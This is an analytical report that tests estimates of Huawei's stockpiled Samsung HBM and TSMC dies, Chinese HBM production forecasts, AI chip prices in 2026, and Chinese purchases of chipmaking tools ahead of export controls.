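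These figures imply that Samsung supplied 4.4 million stacks in other months and that 1.6 million came by other routes. The article doesn't give a start date for the count or explain how the firm arrived at it.

In April 2025, the same firm wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the ban, but in September it gave 13 million as the total for all of China. Both statements can't be exactly right if Baidu, Tencent and others kept some of the memory for themselves. It's also unclear whether the September total includes HBM that reached China after the ban. The firm said that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, had been sending HBM2E through a company that packaged it with cheap logic dies so that buyers in China could remove the memory.

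Grunewald and Akula also give a figure of 7 million stacks for the month before the rule took full effect, and add 6 million that Huawei and Baidu bought from Samsung earlier. The total is again 13 million, but in their account all of it came from Samsung. They present the 7 million as already reported, so their article is not an independent count.

One reason to believe the total of 13 million stacks is that Huawei had a use for that many. The dies it got from TSMC needed about 11.6 million, and SMIC was beginning to make more dies. But both the die and stack figures come from the same firm, and Huawei needing the memory doesn't prove that it got that much.

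### What seven million stacks would mean for Samsung

Samsung's HBM2E stacks hold up to 16 gigabytes each, and the 910C uses stacks of that size for a total of 128 gigabytes. Seven million 16-gigabyte stacks would hold 112 million gigabytes, but the total would be lower if some were the 8-gigabyte version.

Grunewald and Akula value the seven million stacks at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each, which is about $9 per gigabyte. At $10 per gigabyte, a stack would cost $160 and all seven million would cost $1.12 billion. Buyers in a hurry may have paid more, and at $15 per gigabyte the total would be $1.7 billion.

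Sums like these are too small to stand out in Samsung's overall accounts. Gartner (2025) put the company's 2024 chip revenue at $66.5 billion. At $160 each, all 11.4 million stacks that Samsung is said to have supplied would be worth $1.8 billion, less than 3 percent of that revenue.

Samsung's HBM revenue alone would be a better comparison, but Samsung gives only growth rates for it, so it has to be estimated from the company's total DRAM revenue. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025), that total fell 19 percent from the previous quarter to $9.1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, so it was about $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024. The table shows what this implies if HBM made up 15 to 30 percent of Samsung's DRAM revenue, a range assumed because the company lagged in HBM but sold a great deal of other DRAM.

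| Assumed HBM share of DRAM revenue | HBM revenue, last quarter of 2024 | Average month | Seven million stacks as share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.7 billion | $0.6 billion | 66% |
| 20% | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion | 50% |
| 30% | $3.4 billion | $1.1 billion | 33% |

If Samsung shipped all seven million stacks in December, its HBM sales to China that month at least equaled its average monthly sales worldwide that quarter. In the middle row, they were one and a half times that average.

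The number looks much less strange when spread over the quarter. In the bottom row, China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue would then have been 33 percent, slightly more than the 30 percent that the Reuters source gave for the first half of the year.

Samsung told investors on January 31, 2025 that its HBM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was 1.9 times that of the previous quarter, which narrows the range a little. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025) compared the revenue with a year earlier instead, but *삼성전자 4분기 반도체 영업익 2.9조…1분기 실적 개선 제한적* (Hwang, 2025) quoted Samsung executive Kim Jae-june comparing it with the previous quarter.

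Kim said that Samsung had supplied more HBM3E to several makers of graphics processors and to data-center customers, and that HBM3E had overtaken HBM3. In the published accounts of the call, he didn't mention a rush of Chinese orders.

If China's share of HBM revenue was also 30 percent in the third quarter, selling it seven million stacks in the fourth quarter would explain slightly more than a third of the growth in the table's bottom row, almost three-quarters in the middle row, and more than all of it in the top row. In the top-row case, sales to everyone else would have had to fall, which is hard to reconcile with Kim's account. Seven million stacks is therefore believable only if HBM made up about a fifth or more of Samsung's DRAM revenue.

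The Korea Times reported that Samsung also said its HBM revenue had come in slightly below its own expectations, partly because of "geopolitical issues". The shortfall is easier to explain if Samsung had been selling steadily to China and expected to sell even more. It would be surprising if the company had just made an extra billion dollars from one month of panic buying.

Samsung's plan to move to newer memory also fits poorly with the estimate. At $10 per gigabyte for all HBM, the middle and bottom rows imply that Samsung sold the equivalent of 21 to 32 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the second half of 2024. If only a tenth of that was older memory, as Samsung had planned, it sold two to three million older stacks to all its customers combined in those six months. But Samsung made the plan in January, before Chinese companies had bought much and it knew how long its trouble with Nvidia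 would last. It probably kept making HBM2E because Chinese customers kept buying it.

Samsung's results for the following quarter give some support for a surge of roughly this size. Its DRAM revenue fell by 19 percent, or $2.1 billion. TrendForce attributed the fall mainly to Samsung no longer being able to sell HBM directly to China and shipping much less HBM3E while it redesigned the product. If China had bought $1.12 billion of HBM in the last quarter of 2024, losing those sales would explain about half of the fall. If China had bought only a million stacks, the loss would have been about $160 million, and TrendForce would have had little reason to mention it. But these figures are quarterly, so they can't show how much of the memory was shipped in December.

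Korean trade figures can't easily settle the question either, because the international customs code for memory chips, 8542.32, covers ordinary DRAM and flash memory as well as HBM. A jump in Korean memory exports to China in December could come from any of the three. Some of the HBM stacks may also have gone to Hong Kong or Taiwan first, since CoAsia distributed Samsung's HBM throughout Greater China.

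### One month or one quarter

Production time is the strongest reason to doubt that Samsung shipped all seven million stacks in December. A 16-gigabyte stack of HBM2E contains eight DRAM dies, so seven million stacks need 56 million dies. About 580 dies of 110 square millimeters fit on a standard wafer, so Samsung would have needed nearly 100,000 wafers even if every die and stack had worked. For comparison, Patel and colleagues put CXMT's entire output at a little over 250,000 wafers a month in 2025.

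It takes several months to turn a blank wafer into a finished, tested memory stack, so everything Samsung shipped in December was already finished or well into production when BIS announced the rule on December 2.

Samsung, like its customers, knew that a rule was coming and might have built up a large stock in advance. But holding that stock until December would have been risky, because nobody outside the government knew whether there would be a grace period. If the rule had taken effect at once, Samsung would have been left with a billion dollars' worth of old memory that few other customers wanted. Chinese buyers had no reason to wait either, because they had been trying to get as much as they could since early 2024 and from August expected the rule at any time.

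The pace of earlier sales supports the same conclusion. If Samsung shipped its other 4.4 million stacks to China between January and November, it averaged about 400,000 a month. Shipping seven million in December would have required more than 17 times that rate, or about 240,000 stacks a day. If the seven million instead cover October to December, the monthly rate rose nearly fivefold, from about 490,000 to 2.3 million, but Samsung could have prepared for that increase over several months.

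The figure of seven million much more plausibly covers October to December than the "1-month gap" to which Patel and colleagues assign it. Just after giving the figure, they write that Samsung exported as much as it could to China "in that one quarter", and that these exports made up most of China's HBM. They may have estimated the shipments from quarterly data and then assigned the whole amount to the grace period.

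The total of 13 million is better supported than the timing. The Reuters figure can be used to roughly estimate purchases before the last quarter. If Samsung's HBM revenue in each of the first two quarters of 2024 was no higher than in the third, China's 30 percent share would have amounted to at most 4.4 million stacks using the middle row of the table, or 6.6 million using the bottom row. The true number was probably lower, because Samsung's HBM sales were growing. Adding a few million stacks from the first nine months to seven million from the last quarter gives roughly the 11.4 million that SemiAnalysis attributes to Samsung.

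This check depends on an assumed price, an assumed HBM share, and one unnamed source for China's share. The real total could be several million higher or lower without contradicting the public figures. No company or government has confirmed it.

If Samsung shipped the seven million stacks evenly over the quarter, only about 2.3 million went to China in December. Shipments probably sped up toward the deadline, so the December figure may have been three or four million. Either way, Chinese companies had received most of their stockpile before BIS announced the rule.

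## How long the stockpiled memory lasted

Huawei doesn't publish how much memory it holds. Analysts estimate what is left by taking the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies reportedly bought and subtracting the memory in the chips Huawei has made since.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues made a simple estimate that the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and they expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of that year. In 2026, Epoch AI made a more detailed estimate that Huawei had entered the year with enough memory for another 280,000 910Cs.

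### What Huawei had left at the start of 2026

Epoch AI assumes that every stack holds 16 gigabytes and that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei. It then subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 from Huawei's share. Huawei made about 300,000 of the older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes (four stacks), and 610,000 of the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes (eight stacks). Epoch AI also assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent, meaning one in five assembled chips fails and its memory is lost.

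| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 working 910Bs | −1.2 million |
| In 610,000 working 910Cs | −4.9 million |
| Lost in failed packages | −1.5 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At this yield Huawei spends ten stacks on each working 910C, so 2.8 million stacks make 280,000 chips. If each 910B counts as half a 910C, the calculation fits on one line:

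910Cs left = (stockpile × Huawei's share × packaging yield ÷ 8) − 760,000

With Epoch AI's figures, the part in brackets comes to 1.04 million, which is the total number of 910Cs the stockpile could yield. Huawei had used almost three-quarters of the stockpile by the end of 2025. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | 910Cs left at the start of 2026 |
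|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Huawei's share 70% | 150,000 |
| Huawei's share 90% | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield 70% | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield 90% | 410,000 |
| Stockpile of 10 million stacks | 40,000 |
| Stockpile of 11.4 million stacks | 150,000 |
| Stockpile of 15 million stacks | 440,000 |

Small errors greatly change the estimate of how much memory remained, because it is the difference between two large numbers. If the stockpile was 10 percent smaller than Epoch AI assumes, 37 percent less would have remained. If Huawei got 70 percent of 11.4 million stacks and its packaging yield was also 70 percent, it would have run out of stockpiled memory before the end of 2025, as Patel and colleagues expected.

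None of the three assumptions is well established. Epoch AI justifies the 80 percent share only when it applies it to smuggled memory, saying that it matches Huawei's share of China's AI chip production. This is a sensible guess, but a company that expects a ban may buy more than its usual share, or less if its competitors buy faster.

The stockpile's start date matters as much as any of these factors. Epoch AI treats the 13 million stacks as memory that Huawei and others stockpiled in the last few months of 2024, so it leaves out the chips Huawei made earlier that year. But Chinese companies had been buying heavily since early 2024, and some of those purchases are probably in the 13 million. Huawei could have put that memory into chips within months.

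Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs and the packaging yield was 80 percent, the two years together used 9.8 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, leaving enough for only about 57,000 more 910Cs. With a share of 76 percent instead of 80, nothing would have been left. The two forecasts may therefore differ mainly in which chips they count against the stockpile.

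Smuggled memory would have made the stockpile last longer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used some in its 2025 chips, saving enough of the stockpile for about 150,000 more 910Cs and raising the total for 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. It calls this part of its estimate highly speculative. It estimated the amount of smuggled memory by dividing the unusually high revenue of two distributors by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At $30 per gigabyte, the amount would be half as large, and the total for 2026 would be 355,000.

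By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei made about 54,000 910Cs a month in 2025. At that pace, memory for 57,000 chips would last until early February 2026, memory for 280,000 until early June, and memory for 430,000 until late August.

The little outside evidence available fits the later dates better. In March 2025, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cited a CSIS finding that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production. On August 28, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the chip was already sold out. This could mean that the memory was running down, or that Huawei was still making plenty of 910Cs and customers wanted even more.

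### The stock of logic dies

Huawei also stockpiled logic dies from TSMC, which Patel and colleagues put at more than 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, counted nearly 3 million chips that matched the design and likely ended up with Huawei, the South China Morning Post reported. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

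The 910B has one die and four stacks, the same ratio as the 910C, so Huawei's 10.4 million stacks were enough for 2.6 million dies whichever chip it built.

If TSMC made 2.9 million dies, Huawei had 300,000 more than it had memory for. But it had already put some of those dies into chips in 2024, perhaps with memory not counted in the 13 million stacks. If CSIS's figure is closer, dies were scarcer than memory from the beginning. The two stockpiles were so closely matched that we can't tell from the TSMC dies alone which ran short first.

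When SMIC's dies are counted as well, memory was what limited Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025, instead of 805,000, if it had had memory for every die that TSMC and SMIC could supply. By that estimate, dies for 370,000 chips went unused. In September 2025 they expected the foreign memory to run out by December and the TSMC dies to last until about June 2026 at the latest.

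A shortage of memory would also have limited Huawei more than a shortage of TSMC dies, because SMIC would be able to replace the dies by the time they ran out. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small percentage of its most advanced capacity. They estimated that in 2026 Huawei could build over 5 million 910Cs if it had enough memory, but about 300,000 with the memory that Chinese companies could make.

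The research firm TechInsights opened some samples of Huawei's 910C and found foreign dies and memory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This confirms that Huawei was drawing on both stockpiles, but it doesn't establish what share of all 910Cs contained those parts.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Patel and colleagues concluded from this shortage that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory, and fewer than it made in 2025 if no memory was smuggled into China.

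Epoch AI instead estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000. The table splits that total by the source of the memory and converts the chips into H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's total of 880,000. An Ascend 950-series chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the 950s contribute about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The other 340,000 must come from the 430,000 910Cs, which makes each 910C worth about 0.79 of an H100.

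| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpile left at the start of 2026 | 910C | 280,000 | 220,000 |
| Stockpile saved by smuggled memory in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 | 120,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

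The forecast that output would fall was wrong about the total but holds up well for chips with HBM. Huawei made about 800,000 of those in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 750,000. Without the two rows that depend on smuggling, the estimate drops to 520,000, 35 percent less than in 2025. Patel and colleagues did not foresee that Huawei would get half its output from a chip that doesn't use HBM. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models.

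Counting units also exaggerates the growth in Huawei's output. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two, so a 910B should have about 0.4 times the computing power of an H100. On that basis, Patel and colleagues' breakdown of Huawei's 2025 output comes to about 575,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026 the number of chips rises by almost 90 percent, but their combined computing power by only about 50 percent.

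All of these 2026 figures are model estimates. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, and the number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so neither is a count of chips delivered. The rows for the 950DT are the most doubtful, because Huawei scheduled that chip for the last quarter of the year and its memory is the hardest to get.

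### A chip designed to do without HBM

Epoch AI infers that the 950PR does not use HBM, which would explain the chip's low memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules also sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The inference is consistent with what CXMT was making when Huawei began mass production: a lot of low-power phone memory (LPDDR) and hardly any HBM. CXMT may have designed a memory for Huawei that follows no industry standard.

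Huawei itself calls its memory HBM. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) noted in November that the company had not named a source for it and that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. If both points are right, the memory in hundreds of thousands of 950PRs is hard to explain unless Epoch AI's inference is correct or Huawei has an unidentified supplier. In either case, the chip doesn't use memory from the Samsung stockpile.

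The 950PR's slower memory limits what it is good for. Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of a model's weights and has to read all of them for each new piece of text. The 910C can do this 32 times a second, and the 950PR only 16 times. Slower memory matters much less for reading prompts, the job Huawei intends the 950PR for. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's estimated units for 2026 and 43 percent of their computing power, but only about 31 percent of their memory bandwidth.

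Huawei also made the logic dies smaller. The 950PR and 950DT have two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield, because it now relies on SMIC for most of its dies and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect density, 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get 3.3 times as many working dies from each wafer. Each finished chip is less powerful than a 910C, but each wafer would still provide about twice as much computing power. The new design therefore helps Huawei cope with running out of TSMC dies as well as with the memory shortage.

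### Memory made in China

The 950DT is meant for the work that the 950PR does badly, but it can't use the remaining Samsung stockpile. Epoch AI expects a 2026 version with 96 gigabytes of memory in four 24-gigabyte stacks, while the stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each and are too slow. Huawei therefore needs new HBM, and its legal source is Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT and the smaller XMC.

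Forecasts of 2026 production seem to differ enormously, partly because they use different units. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The lower number is 2 million divided by eight, with no allowance for failed packages.

Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese companies to make about 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips, but they must have meant stacks. With eight stacks per chip and the 70 percent yield they assume, 7 million stacks would be enough for 612,500 chips. A stack of HBM contains eight or more DRAM dies, so 7 million dies would make at most 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 chips. Their forecast is more than three times that of Patel and colleagues.

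In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that CXMT set aside about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will set aside about 30,000 at the end of 2026. They assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks made from good dies survive assembly.

On those numbers, CXMT would make about 530,000 stacks a month, or 6.4 million a year, from 30,000 wafers a month. This assumes its dies are about as large as those in HBM2E, so that a wafer holds about 580. Of those, 203 work, which is enough for 25 stacks of eight, and about 18 of the stacks survive.

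But CXMT reaches that rate only at the end of 2026. Epoch AI accounts for the gradual increase and for the five months needed to turn a blank wafer into a finished AI chip. Together, these corrections cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters, which would bring 6.4 million stacks down to 1.6 million. Grunewald and Akula's figure of 7 million would make sense if they assumed that CXMT would run at roughly its year-end capacity all year.

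| Forecast for 2026 | As published | In stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million stacks | 2 million |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 7 million "dies" | 7 million |
| Wang and colleagues, June 2026 | 30,000 wafers a month by year-end | 1.6 million, with Epoch AI's timing |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Memory for 240,000 950DTs | 1.6 million |

The last row assumes an 80 percent packaging yield and follows Epoch AI in allocating three-quarters of CXMT's memory output and all of XMC's to Huawei. It agrees with the row above but does not independently confirm it, because Epoch AI built its model on SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates.

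Even 1.6 million stacks would replace only a small part of the stockpile. At 24 gigabytes each, they would hold 38 million gigabytes, while Huawei used about 117 million in 2025, including memory lost in failed packages. Huawei would also have to share the stacks with other Chinese chip designers. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. If production rises steadily to that level and yields stay the same, CXMT would deliver about 7 million stacks in 2027, roughly the number Huawei used in 2025.

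News from the second half of 2026 suggests that the figure of 1.6 million was too optimistic. In August, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited one person who said limited production would begin over the next two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of the output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and the memory performed more like HBM3 in tests.

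Wafers for the memory in a chip finished in 2026 have to enter production by about July. In June, Wang and colleagues described a company that was still struggling to make eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip that generation. Huawei is therefore unlikely to get enough memory for anywhere near 240,000 950DTs this year. If it got none, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

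Other suppliers can't fill the gap yet. JHICC, another Chinese memory maker, produces HBM2E, the generation that the 910C uses, but TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described its output as small and mostly for testing and niche uses. In November, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce, but the design still has to be manufactured.

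CXMT could make more HBM by making less ordinary memory. Wccftech reported that it planned to devote a large part of its DRAM production to HBM3, but Wang and colleagues estimate that 30,000 wafers would be less than a tenth of its capacity at the end of 2026. The company has good commercial reasons to keep HBM's share small, because ordinary DRAM earns higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect HBM's share to grow mainly because the Chinese government wants it to.

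It is less clear which step of production will hold CXMT back. Tom's Hardware expected Chinese companies to reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027 but warned that packaging could limit them. Wang and colleagues call stacking the main obstacle, but in their figures CXMT loses 65 percent of its DRAM dies before stacking begins and 30 percent of its stacks afterward.

### Prices and the shortage in late 2026

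Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reported in September 2026 that Huawei and its competitor Cambricon had sharply raised their prices. *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported that Huawei's 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 since the start of the year, and its 950PR from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for the 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier.

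These price increases are weaker evidence of a shrinking stockpile than they seem. The 950PR probably contains no HBM, yet its price rose by a third, compared with 22 percent for the 910C. Ordinary memory had also become much more expensive. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that CXMT's average DRAM price more than quadrupled in the three quarters to March 2026.

The price gap between the two 950s is more informative because they use the same logic dies and differ mainly in their memory. The 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan (roughly $24,000) more, or about $6,000 for each of its four memory stacks. Some of that must be profit and extra packaging cost, but buyers are evidently paying thousands of dollars for each stack of fast memory.

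A broker's quote supports the same conclusion. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relayed a Shenzhen broker's quote of about $4,000, presumably for one stack. The HBM2E that Chinese companies stockpiled probably cost around $160 a stack in 2024. The newer stacks hold more and run faster, but that explains only a small part of the 25-fold difference.

Stan also reported that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM. This shows that Huawei lacks memory for its newest chips, but it doesn't prove that the Samsung stockpile is gone, since those chips can't use it. Huawei could be turning away orders for the 950DT while it still has enough HBM2E to make 910Cs for a few more months.

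## Chipmaking tools bought ahead of US, Dutch and Japanese rules

Chinese factories can replace the foreign memory and logic dies in Huawei's chips only if they have the machines to make their own. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different machines, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigated tool sales to China. Five companies sell an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking tools: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

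A ban on chipmaking tools requires action by the US, Dutch and Japanese governments. The US usually acted first, and Chinese factories kept buying from the Netherlands and Japan until those governments followed.

### The gap between American and allied rules

The October 2022 rule mainly restricted American companies and engineers, so ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling most of their products from the Netherlands and Japan.

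ASML matters most because it dominates lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The Netherlands has kept ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China, but it allowed sales of immersion scanners, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. A factory can use these scanners to make 7-nanometer chips like Huawei's by exposing the finest layers several times.

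| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | United States | Restricts tools for advanced chips |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan | Requires licenses for 23 types of tools |
| September 1, 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licenses for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners |
| January 1, 2024 | Netherlands | ASML's licenses to ship those scanners to China have run out |
| December 2, 2024 | United States | Restricts more tools and 140 more entities, but exempts tools shipped from 33 countries |
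| April 1, 2025 | Netherlands | Requires licenses for more measuring and inspection tools |

Japan's rule took effect nine and a half months after the American one, and the Dutch rule almost eleven months after. ASML could still ship the newer scanners until the end of 2023, so for those machines the gap was close to fifteen months. Buyers also had advance notice, because both governments had announced their plans in March 2023.

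Patel and colleagues say that allied rules often come six months after the American ones or never, and that Chinese companies rush to order years' worth of equipment in the meantime. Japanese toolmakers benefit especially because buyers pay extra for fast delivery.

The December 2024 rule could have closed the gap. It extended US authority to any foreign tool containing a chip made with American technology, which covers practically every modern tool. But it exempted tools shipped from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. CSIS describes the exemption as a reward for countries with their own export controls.

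Dutch and Japanese controls match the American ones fairly well for tools useful only for advanced chips, but poorly for the much larger group of tools that can make both old and new chips. The United States restricts that larger group only for particular factories. That December, the United States added three factories linked to Huawei (SwaySure, PST and SiEn) to the Entity List, its main list of restricted buyers, but US law still did not require ASML or Tokyo Electron to stop selling to them.

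The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from all five toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to Chinese firms already on a US restricted list fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such firms more than tripled, to $4.2 billion. Some of these lists only restrict investment or carry a warning, so the figures overstate how much trade the American rules would have stopped. But the sales moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if buyers were switching to suppliers the rules didn't reach.

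The American rules also had gaps. From 2021 to 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The approved tools were probably for older kinds of chips.

### How much China bought

Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose by three-quarters in two years and then held steady. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put it at $49.3 billion in 2025, 0.5% below the 2024 record.

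| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending on tools | $28.3 billion | $36.6 billion | $49.6 billion | $49.3 billion |
| China's share of ASML's immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% | – |
| China's share of all ASML lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% | – |

The ASML rows count machines and come from the House committee's report. By revenue, China's share of ASML's 2024 sales was only 36 percent, because EUV machines cost far more and none went to China.

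The five toolmakers together sold China $38 billion of tools and services in fiscal 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose from 25 to 39 percent. By these figures, their sales to the rest of the world fell about 13 percent, from roughly $69 billion to just under $60 billion. In the third quarter of 2023, for example, worldwide tool sales were 11 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Circuits Assembly's *Q3 Semiconductor Equipment Billings Drop 11%, SEMI Reports*, while Chinese demand for tools to make older chips was strong.

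Weak demand elsewhere helped Chinese buyers get machines quickly, but it explains little of the rise in China's share. If sales to everyone else had held steady, China would still have made up 36 percent of the five companies' revenue in 2024.

Chinese customs data cited by TrendForce (2025) show a similar total of $47.1 billion in imports in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan. The two totals may not match exactly because SEMI counts toolmakers' billings, while customs data record goods at the border.

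The customs figures are much less reliable for showing which country's companies made the sales. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reported that direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion. Yet TrendForce noted that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA took in nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. American companies ship many of their tools from factories in Southeast Asia, and China imported $5.7 billion worth from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia that year. Even if all of those machines were American, the three routes would total only about $11 billion. Shipments from other countries, service contracts and different accounting years would have to explain the rest.

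The next table gives China's share of each company's revenue. The ASML figures for 2024 and 2025 and the fiscal 2025 figures for the American companies come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. The Tokyo Electron figures and the ASML forecast come from its *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Lam's earlier shares are derived from the House committee's data.

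| Toolmaker | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|
| ASML | 36% in 2024, 29% in 2025, about 20% expected in 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | Above 40% in fiscal 2025, about 35% expected the year after |
| Lam Research | 26% in fiscal 2023, 42% in fiscal 2024, above 30% in fiscal 2025 |
| Applied Materials, KLA | Each above 30% in fiscal 2025 |

### Stockpiling or ordinary expansion

Nobody has published a count of Chinese tools sitting unused, so the case for stockpiling depends on when companies bought and what they chose.

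ASML's orders are the best evidence of stockpiling. After the Dutch government restricted the company's newer scanners, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, and orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The United States restricted the 1980i only for certain advanced factories, and anyone in the industry could guess that wider restrictions might follow. But a company that needed scanners for a new factory and could no longer buy the newer models would also have ordered the 1980i. Only the increase beyond the lost orders for newer machines suggests hoarding, and the House committee doesn't give the unit numbers needed to calculate it.

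Later sales should help settle the question, because a company with years of spare machines ought to buy less. In mid-2025, SEMI expected Chinese spending to fall from its 2024 record, but spending barely changed, and SEMI (2025) reported a notable rise in shipments to China in the third quarter. SEMI attributed the year's spending to Chinese chipmakers investing in older kinds of chips and some advanced capacity. That fits steady expansion better than a one-time rush, though companies that feared another rule might also have kept buying.

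The five leading Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China fell by 10 percent in the year to March 2026, the first drop ever, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). ASML has called the recent Chinese buying abnormally high.

Growth elsewhere can't alone explain ASML's forecast that China's share of its sales would fall from 29 to 20 percent in 2026. If its Chinese sales stayed constant, its total sales would have to grow by 45 percent. SEMI (2026) forecast in July that the world market would grow by 23 percent. At that rate, China would still make up 24 percent of ASML's sales. ASML was therefore expecting to sell less to China, unless it expected to grow much faster than the market.

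Even a real fall in imports doesn't necessarily mean that factories are using up stockpiled tools, because they are also buying more Chinese ones. Chinese tools made up about 14 percent of China's market in 2023, according to the House committee. 이 (2026), in *중 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, put them at about 23 percent of Chinese companies' spending on new tools and 35 percent of installed tools. 이 adds that a worldwide tool shortage is pushing Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers.

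The gap between 23 and 35 percent may exist because foreign machines cost more, so they make up a larger share of spending than of machines. This is a simpler explanation than firms buying foreign machines and leaving them uninstalled.

Chinese companies spent about $51 billion extra on chipmaking tools from 2023 to 2025 if their spending would otherwise have stayed at its 2022 level, or about $23 billion extra if it would have grown by 15 percent a year anyway. These figures are rough limits on the amount of early buying. Much of the extra money probably paid for factories that China would have built later even without the rules, and those machines are now running. If so, most of the buffer is capacity that arrived early, and a smaller part is spare equipment.

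### Huawei and CXMT

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking tools in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, 27 percent more than in 2023. That would make it the world's fourth-largest customer for these tools, with about 15 percent of all Chinese spending.

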